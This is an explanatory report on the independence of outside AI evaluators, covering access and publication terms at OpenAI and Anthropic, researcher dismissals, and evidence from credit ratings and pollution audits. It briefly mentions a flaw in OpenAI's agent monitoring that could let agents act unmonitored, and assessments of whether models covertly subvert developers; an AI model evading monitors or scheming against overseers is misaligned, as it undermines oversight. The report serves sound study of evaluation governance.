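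According to Reuters, the evaluators said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

These statements are compatible, because an evaluator can believe each of its conclusions and still word them more gently, or leave out a doubtful point to avoid a dispute. The published findings are harsh, so the researchers probably did not omit anything central out of fear. It is much harder to say whether fear affected the emphasis. That would require comparing the drafts, and the researchers may not know what they would have written if they had never expected to ask a developer for access again.

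METR and Redwood worked under stricter publication terms in another project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. A reader of the summary was therefore less likely to spot a gap than a reader of the Hugging Face report.

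### The pledges and the dispute over publication

In September the heads of two leading developers made much broader promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic's plan was for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

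Evaluators and researchers quickly set out what they thought such promises should mean. In an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they asked developers to:

- use organisations that are meaningfully independent of them and have full editorial control;
- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree;
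- let evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- give them access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter would allow some redaction, but only for a limited time and to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. More than 200 researchers had signed by October, including the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The heads of several organisations that evaluate AI had also signed. These organisations would gain from wider access, so the letter is partly a bargaining position, although many other signatories do not run such organisations. The letter's protections also leave a gap, because a developer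 could refrain from suing an evaluator or cutting its funding and still not invite it back.

The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Two unnamed people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Both companies disputed the overall account.

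Anthropic replied that it was not accurate to say it sought significant control in all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

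Anthropic's distinction is partly justified, because a new evaluator may misread a model's behaviour or unknowingly publish a secret, and comments from the company can prevent both. But a right to comment would be enough to correct mistakes. A right to approve means that the new evaluator has to satisfy the company it is judging before it can publish freely, and by the time it gains its independence, it may have learned to write reports that the company likes.

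### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. The dismissals became part of the dispute over outside evaluation because the two sides disagreed about whether contact with evaluators was the real reason for them, a pretext or neither.

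Korbak wrote that OpenAI attributed his dismissal to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

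OpenAI denied that the researchers' safety concerns played any part in their firing. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the investigation had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their public letter, but did not say what this was. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter that developers must preserve the ability to monitor advanced models, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

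The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private, since employment investigations often involve other people and real secrets. The former employees know what the company told them, but they have a stake in the story and may not know everything the investigation found. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, which reflects OpenAI's reputation more than the facts.

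The dismissals may harm outside evaluators' work whichever account is right. Employees who read about them can see that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, but they cannot tell which conversations are risky. Wang described the message to remaining staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". If OpenAI is right and the three broke a clear rule, a written explanation of what staff may tell evaluators would reassure everyone else. Without one, cautious employees have reason to say less than the rule allows.

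### The November terms

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce studies model behaviour, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

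The terms differ widely. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Mother Jones, and the announcements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A dash means that none of these sources reports the term.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
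| Interviews | Staff whom OpenAI selects | – | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | – |
| Attestation of what staff say | Needed unless Apollo can establish the point independently | – | – | – |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | – |

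Apollo's agreement has the clearest plan. Its team of six will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property.

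METR's assessment covers one very large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended), and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

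Transluce published its terms in the most detail. Its staff will see raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. But Transluce says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for further access and will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It takes no payment for the pilot.

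Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter in a personal capacity eight weeks earlier. His organisation then accepted less access than the letter's stated minimum, and a redaction rule that covers all non-public information instead of a few critical interests. This was probably sensible, since Transluce should learn more from six weeks inside OpenAI than from staying outside, and the two organisations plan a broader assessment early in 2027. Accepting these terms also suggests that even a respected evaluator has little bargaining power. Transluce now has a further reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI during the pilot, because they have not finalised the details of the next assessment.

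Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Such work can make models safer, but the public should not expect the same kind of verdict from Goodfire as from Apollo.

### What an attestation rule does

Attestation is the least familiar of these terms. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for several days during training. Apollo can publish the finding if it has logs that show the failure. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the statement formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the information.

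OpenAI has fair reasons to want such a rule. An employee may be mistaken, have incomplete information, or accidentally reveal a secret, and a published remark could look like the company's official position. The rule also gives Apollo an incentive to look for better evidence than hearsay.

The rule handles disagreements inside the company poorly. If one engineer thinks a safeguard is inadequate and her managers think it is fine, there may be no log that settles the matter. OpenAI can honestly decline to attest to her opinion because the company does not share it. Readers would then learn that OpenAI declined an attestation, but not that an engineer had a serious doubt. A better rule might let Apollo publish such opinions anonymously, labeled as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's reply. But names would be easy to guess on a small team, which would worry some employees after the October dismissals.

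### The objections and OpenAI's replies

Much of the criticism compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx told NPR that an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues would be a strange one.

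Her point about Slack is a good one, because internal messages can reveal problems an evaluator had not thought to ask about. Interviews with selected staff are better suited to filling in details of problems the evaluator already knows about. Slack also contains customer information, personal matters and competitively sensitive plans, so unrestricted access would be a lot to ask. A supervised search for agreed topics would miss some of the unexpected problems but still find many of them.

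Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and can set different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, but anyone can check the terms on which its argument rests. The complaint about differing terms is the weaker of its two objections, since a study of training needs different access from a study of tests. thezvi makes the stronger criticism that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. As in the Hugging Face inquiry, the outside assessors mainly examine models and tests and pay little attention to the company's own conduct.

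Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were still negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer. This is one dismissed employee's recollection, but it suggests that the September pledge had not yet changed how OpenAI negotiated.

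OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting a statement from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said on X that they would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

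The point about standards is partly right. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining the word. But evaluators had already written AEF-1, a standard for their operating conditions, and METR, SecureBio and Transluce had begun to use it before the November announcement. Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI according to AEF-1. OpenAI could therefore have started from AEF-1, even if it did not cover every detail of working inside a company.

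Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. Reuters reports that developers worry about evaluators carrying what they learn to rivals. The developers discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The worry is reasonable, because an evaluator who learns a new training method at one company will still know it when working at a competitor. But to judge a model's risks, evaluators often need to know how it was trained.

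Some precautions protect secrets with little harm to the evaluation. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring system, the outside researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left its premises, so they could read the material but not easily take it away. Escorting evaluators does more harm, because employees are less likely to criticise a safeguard when an escort is in the room. Banning evaluators from working for two developers at once would protect secrets better, but few organisations can do this work, and some of their value comes from comparing companies.

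A developer can also send the full evidence to someone other than the public or a competitor. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring the committee disputes over access or redactions. The committee can see whether OpenAI removed something important. But it is part of OpenAI's own governance, so its review reassures the public only as far as the public trusts the committee. A government body could do the same job and be more independent of the company.

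### An unfavourable review of Anthropic

Developers that control evaluators' access can still receive unfavorable reviews. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to non-public material and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

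Anthropic based part of its case on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought that the survey had too few respondents, that its questions were too coarse, and that its results gave little information about the overall level of risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's larger objection was that the report did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which might also be dangerous. METR wrote that if it had to rely solely on the evidence in the report, it would probably disagree with Anthropic's conclusion.

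METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. The most capable model the report covered was Claude Opus 4.6. Since its release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that it could not do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of those domains. METR published its original review and an updated version that reflected the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that readers use the original.

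The review is good evidence that evaluators with privileged access sometimes criticise their hosts. The criticism did not end METR's access, since METR later assessed Claude Opus 5.5 and the pace of AI research inside Anthropic. OpenAI also signed with METR in November, after METR had published unflattering findings on the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's monitoring. Evaluators who expect any harsh finding to end their access may be too pessimistic.

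The evidence has limits, though. METR rejected Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion, and a finding that the model was dangerous would have strained their relationship much more. Anthropic had already published the text METR criticised, so METR could point out many of its flaws without revealing secrets. The public also sees only the criticisms that evaluators decided to publish, so it cannot tell from them how often evaluators held back.

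### Rating a developer that withholds access

Organisations that compare AI developers have to decide how to treat a developer that refuses access. If they leave the refusal out of the rating, they reward it, because a developer that expects poor results can keep evaluators away and look no worse than average, while evaluators expose the faults of developers that let them in.

Penalizing developers that withhold access can help, but it can also go wrong. As a simplified example, suppose four developers would score 80, 60, 40 and 20 with full access, and the rater knows these scores but not which developer has which. If the rater applies no penalty and gives any developer that withholds access the average score of 50, the two lowest-scoring developers will withhold it and gain 10 and 30 points.

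Suppose instead that the rater gives every developer that withholds access the average score of that group. At first all of them might withhold and receive 50. The best developer would then grant access to get its 80, which lowers the average of the others to 40. Now the developer with 60 gains by granting access, and then the one with 40 does too. Only the worst developer still withholds, and the rater can infer its score without a test.

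This works because opening up costs nothing in the example. In reality it may expose trade secrets, so let the cost be worth some number of points to each developer:

| Cost of opening up | Developers that open up | Rating of those that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80, 60 and 40 | 20 |
| 15 points | 80 and 60 | 30 |
| 25 points | 80 only | 40 |

If opening up causes a loss worth 25 points, the developer with 60 stays closed, since it would end up with 35 by opening up and gets 40 by staying closed. Its rating is then 20 points too low, and the worst developer's is 20 points too high. Refusal is still a bad sign, but a weaker one when revealing secrets would harm developers. A rater could penalize refusal more harshly by giving 20 to anyone who refuses. The developer with 60 would then open up and take the 25-point loss, while the developer with 40 would stay closed and look as bad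 as the worst.

A rater who compares developers by the terms they publish can also favour those that give evaluators no access. OpenAI's critics could list its restrictions because OpenAI and the evaluators disclosed many of them. A developer with no embedded evaluators has no such restrictions to disclose, so it comes out ahead if every disclosed restriction lowers the rating. Restricted access should therefore earn a better rating than no access. But raters need to know more than whether outside testing took place. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about outside testing before deployment by naming METR, Apollo and others. That list establishes that testing took place, but raters also need the terms to judge whether the evaluators could see what they needed.

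In its review of Anthropic, METR judged the quality of the evidence separately from the size of the risk. A rater could reasonably handle the penalty the same way for each safety claim. If OpenAI withheld the records of how its staff use its models, for instance, Apollo could not properly check the claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use. The rater should then mark that claim as unsupported, whatever Apollo found about training, but should not treat the missing records as proof that subversion occurred.

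A developer that withholds access should get a lower rating for how well it supports its safety claims. The refusal should count as only modest evidence of danger, and as weaker evidence if the developer explains it and offers a substitute, such as letting a trusted third party see the records. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI declined, which would give raters much of the information they need. They would still have to judge whether each request mattered. An evaluator could ask for far more than its work requires, and a count of refusals would then make a cooperative developer look secretive.

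## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer normally chooses its own outside evaluators. It may also pay them, give them free use of its models or later hire their staff. Polluting factories and bond issuers similarly choose and pay the people who check them, and economists have measured what happened when that arrangement changed.

### Repeat business, shopping and future jobs

An evaluator who hopes to work for the same developer again has a reason to keep it happy. A harsh report may cost the evaluator far more than one fee, especially if the developer also buys other services from it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs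 and pensions. Dependence also rises with the client's share of the evaluator's income. A small nonprofit can absorb the loss of a developer that supplies 5% of its budget, but could close if that share were 60%.

Shopping for a favourable evaluator can bias published evaluations even if every evaluator is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled bond issuers who can obtain several credit ratings and disclose only the most favourable. In the model, each agency's estimate is unbiased, but published ratings are too high on average because issuers choose which ones to disclose.

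A developer that commissions several evaluations and publishes only the highest score gains more when evaluators' scores vary more. Suppose an AI model deserves 50 points, and each evaluator's score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single evaluator gives 50 on average. With two evaluators, the higher score is 60 three times out of four and 40 otherwise, for an average of 55. With three, the average is 57.5. If each score is off by only 1 point, a second evaluation raises the average by just half a point and is hardly worth buying.

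Shopping for a favourable evaluation is therefore useful when evaluators disagree. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, agencies give similar ratings to simple assets, and issuers start to shop only when assets become complex. AI evaluations that depend on judgement probably resemble the complex assets. In the model, competition among agencies also makes the bias worse, because issuers have more ratings to choose from. Training more AI evaluators could have the same effect unless someone other than the developer chooses among them, or the developer has to publish every evaluation it commissions.

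Skreta and Veldkamp considered having investors commission the ratings instead. That reduces the bias but could cause the market for ratings to collapse. AI evaluation has a similar problem, because people who can read a published verdict for free have little reason to pay for it.

Before anyone runs a test, a developer can also ask several evaluators about their methods and terms and hire the one that seems gentlest. The rejected evaluators then have no unfavourable results for an outsider to find. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to make this harder. These would stop a developer from choosing the evaluator that accepts the tightest restrictions, though it could still choose the one with the mildest opinions.

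The hope of a job with a developer can influence the researcher who runs a test, even if the evaluation organisation takes no money from that developer. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied this among credit analysts in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, using other agencies' ratings of the same firms as a benchmark. Analysts who later moved to a firm they rated had given it inflated ratings before they left, but there was no sign that they inflated their ratings of other firms, so they were not simply lenient raters. However, a developer may prefer to hire someone who has found real problems, and an ambitious evaluator who expects this has a reason to be thorough.

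### A rating agency that changed who paid

Until 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings. It then began to charge the issuers, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the change. While investors paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

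The increase came from bonds where Standard & Poor's had more reason to please the issuer, those likely to bring larger fees and those of lower credit quality. The comparison with Moody's rules out explanations that would have affected both agencies, such as a general improvement in the bond market. Standard & Poor's might have changed its methods around the same time for some other reason, but that would explain the increase only if the new methods favoured these bonds in particular.

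Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since Standard & Poor's could have been too strict when investors were paying. Griffin and Tang's study of CDOs is more informative about accuracy because they could see which securities the agencies later downgraded. Jiang, Stanford and Xie provide better evidence on whether payment itself affects an evaluator's verdict.

### The Gujarat experiment

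The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year field experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the others under the old one.

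The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate when compared with the repeat measurements.

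Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the auditors had measured honestly. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

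The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. The heaviest polluters, which had the most to lose from a truthful audit, made most of the cuts.

The experiment is less informative about which part of the new system worked. Random assignment prevents a plant from shopping for an auditor, and a central fee prevents it from rewarding a false report. Repeat measurements make false reports risky for auditors, and paying auditors for accuracy gives them a further reason to report honestly. The treatment plants got the first three changes together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Pay for accuracy began later, so comparing the years gives some evidence of its effect, but by then the auditors also had more experience of having their measurements repeated.

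The central fee was also set high enough to pay for proper measurements, while plants under the old system often paid less than an honest audit cost. Some auditors may have invented readings partly because they could not afford to take them. If so, raising the fee might have helped even if plants had still chosen their auditors. Copying only the random assignment, or only the central fund, might therefore not reduce false passes by 80%.

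Every plant had an audit and chance decided only who did it, so random assignment did not waste anyone's judgement here, unlike in the inspection experiment. An AI scheme could likewise choose evaluators at random without dictating what they investigate.

The Gujarat results apply most directly to AI tests that a second evaluator can repeat. Someone can rerun a coding test on the same version of a model, much as they can measure a chimney's emissions again. An accuracy bonus would be much harder to award for a verdict on "dramatic acceleration".

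### What AI evaluators receive from developers

A fee is only one of the things that can tie an evaluator to a developer.

| Tie | Who can take it away | How it can affect a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for an evaluation | The developer, by hiring someone else next time | The evaluator wants repeat business |
| Free access to models | The developer, often at any time | The evaluator may be unable to work without it |
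| Donation from the developer's staff or investors | The donor | Bad news for the developer may leave the donor with less to give |
| Equity in the developer | Nobody needs to, since its value can fall | The evaluator loses money if the verdict hurts the company |

According to an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR lives on donations and accepts no compensation for its work, but developers give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure model use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that ended the arrangement would disrupt more than one report. Refusing fees removes the most obvious incentive to write a favourable report, but METR could not buy the same access elsewhere, because nobody sells unreleased models on the open market.

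*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. Among twelve African AI evaluation projects, those that designed their own evaluations without controlling the computers, models and funding achieved at most partial independence. The distinction between grants and credits is still useful, although the sample is small and the result is partly a matter of definition, since one sign of independence was being able to criticise a provider without risking access.

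Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* explains that Apollo generally asks its clients for fair market pay, and that it refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome. This has some merit, because an evaluator that lives on donations depends on its donors and may struggle to grow, and a fixed fee gives no direct reward for a favourable finding. But the developer can still decline to hire Apollo again, and the auditors in Gujarat gave false passes without a formal bonus for doing so.

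Transluce permits paid evaluations but had done none by November 2026, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In 2025 it received no money directly from developers, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control, and it holds no equity in developers. It discloses alongside its findings whether it received money from the developer in question, that developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either.

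These donations are less worrying than a fee from Anthropic would be. An Anthropic employee who gives money to an evaluator may well want it to be critical, and no single donor necessarily speaks for the others. But employees whose wealth comes from Anthropic shares will have less to give if those shares fall. Transluce's disclosure lets readers take this into account, although its definition of a "developer employee" covers only people who worked for a developer when they made the donation. It excludes outside investors and former employees who still hold shares.

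*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders recurs across the field, and that funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. The paper relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some ties. Even if every funder means well, agreement between two evaluators is weaker evidence when both depend on the same source of money.

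Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes these funders more broadly in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which fund evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and often prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. He asks readers to imagine the same structure with oil companies and a group that monitors pollution.

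The comparison shows why the public might distrust the evaluators, which is a large part of his point. It does not show that any donor changed a verdict, and which way the donors would push is unclear. Some own stakes that would lose value if a developer failed, but many support this work because they believe AI is dangerous, and they might welcome an alarming result.

LMArena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, began selling evaluations in 2025, and its customers include developers whose models it ranks. It has a reason to protect its reputation, since people would largely ignore rankings they knew were for sale. Rating agencies had the same reason to be careful with CDOs, but they still gave generous ratings. Developers may also fund tests, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

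The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter would require embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, no developer among their owners or governors, and no payment that depends on their findings. The heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, two companies that publish rankings of models, signed it. The conditions apply only to embedded evaluators, so a company can sell services to developers, keep ranking their models and still support the letter.

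### AEF-1 and its critics

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that developers and evaluators should adopt more widely. Transluce's *Governance* page dates this standard to December 2025 and describes the AI Evaluator Forum as a network that Transluce founded and chairs. The standard therefore comes from the profession it covers, as many professional standards do.

AEF-1 covers the conditions of a single evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers particular ties, such as staff who also work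 for the developer or a direct competitor.

People involved in the project responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by sending him the standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that it takes about 19 pages where medical journal editors need one, and still misses ordinary conflicts of interest. The length is a weak objection, because AEF-1 also deals with access, computing power and methods, but the omissions are more serious.

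#### Recent jobs and job offers

The AEF-1 checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses someone who left the developer last month. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. He says the checklist for METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, did not mention that a researcher who worked on the report had moved to METR from OpenAI. He also cites a former OpenAI consultant who contributed to the GPT-4o system card and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of the same model.

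Transluce's own policy also leaves some conflicts to its judgment. It requires staff to report potential conflicts and allows recusal or extra supervision, but its minimum rule excludes only people who currently work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. Someone who recently left a developer and owns no shares in it could evaluate it if Transluce judged the conflict manageable.

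Using evaluators who recently worked at a developer may sometimes be right, because people who have trained frontier models know where problems are likely to be, and many of them learned this at a developer. A rule that kept them out for four years would exclude much of the available expertise. But the journal's 48-month rule concerns disclosure, so a shortage of experts doesn't justify omitting a recent job from the form.

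Job offers are a greater concern, because an evaluator can still try to please a future employer. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No", which was literally correct because the question did not cover job talks. He cites the assessment's own disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks.

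That fits METR's general commitment to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes in his first post, also has a better test than the checklist. Staff should write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Many outsiders would probably trust an assessment less after learning about job talks, unless they also learned that the person in those talks had no say in its conclusions.

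The job talks could have influenced the assessment in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome METR's finding that the company's progress had sped up. Regulators might find it alarming. Several people wrote the assessment, and METR acknowledged some disagreement among them, so one person's hopes may not have had much effect.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence" to form its own conclusions. He may be right about that, but freedom to reach a conclusion is only one part of independence, and Anthropic invited METR, supplied the data and decided on the redactions.

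American cardiology associations, as Bak-Coleman describes their procedures, let a guideline panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, an evaluator in talks about a job could explain a technical system to colleagues without drafting or approving the verdict. METR would lose much less this way than if it had to do without the person's knowledge altogether.

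#### Competitors and relatives

AEF-1 bars the evaluated developer from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, which received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. He acknowledges that it is not clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

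A minority stake would not usually let Anthropic dictate a report. The conflict also matters less for Goodfire than it would for Apollo, because Goodfire's work is mostly for OpenAI's own researchers. But a competitor could gain from a harsh verdict or from confidential information, and OpenAI would have good reason to worry about both. An outright ban on competitor control would therefore protect developers as well as readers.

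Bak-Coleman adds that a person could give shares to a sister and then evaluate the company without having to disclose the gift under any specific question in the checklist. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might still cover the gift, but the evaluator would have to decide that it was relevant. A direct question about close relatives would give evaluators less room to judge in their own favour.

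#### Future access

His objection about future access is harder to fix with a better checklist, because AEF-1 records the conditions under which an evaluator worked, and the developer decides later whether to invite that evaluator back.

METR said in its Frontier Risk Report that it tried not to invite prominent comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, though it stood by its conclusions. According to a reader's comment under the report, METR acknowledged other compromises in a footnote, including allowing companies to leave the exercise silently and withholding some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. If the comment is accurate, METR was unusually candid about a problem that AEF-1 cannot detect.

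A developer could reduce the problem by committing to, for example, four evaluations by the same organisation over two years, whatever the first results are. The evaluator would then have little to lose until the agreement neared its end.

### Pooled funds, random assignment and rotation

In CNBC's report *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who pays for evaluators' work and how the field can find a viable business model. Developers have the most money and the most direct need for evaluations, so it is reasonable for them to pay, but they do not also have to choose the evaluator.

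Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the audit fees of large American companies. Philanthropists could also contribute to the fund.

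Because the contribution depends on spending, a developer could not pay less after a bad report, which is an improvement on direct fees. But if membership is voluntary, the developer could leave the fund, and several developers could threaten to leave together. Even if they compete commercially, they share an interest in cheap and lenient evaluations.

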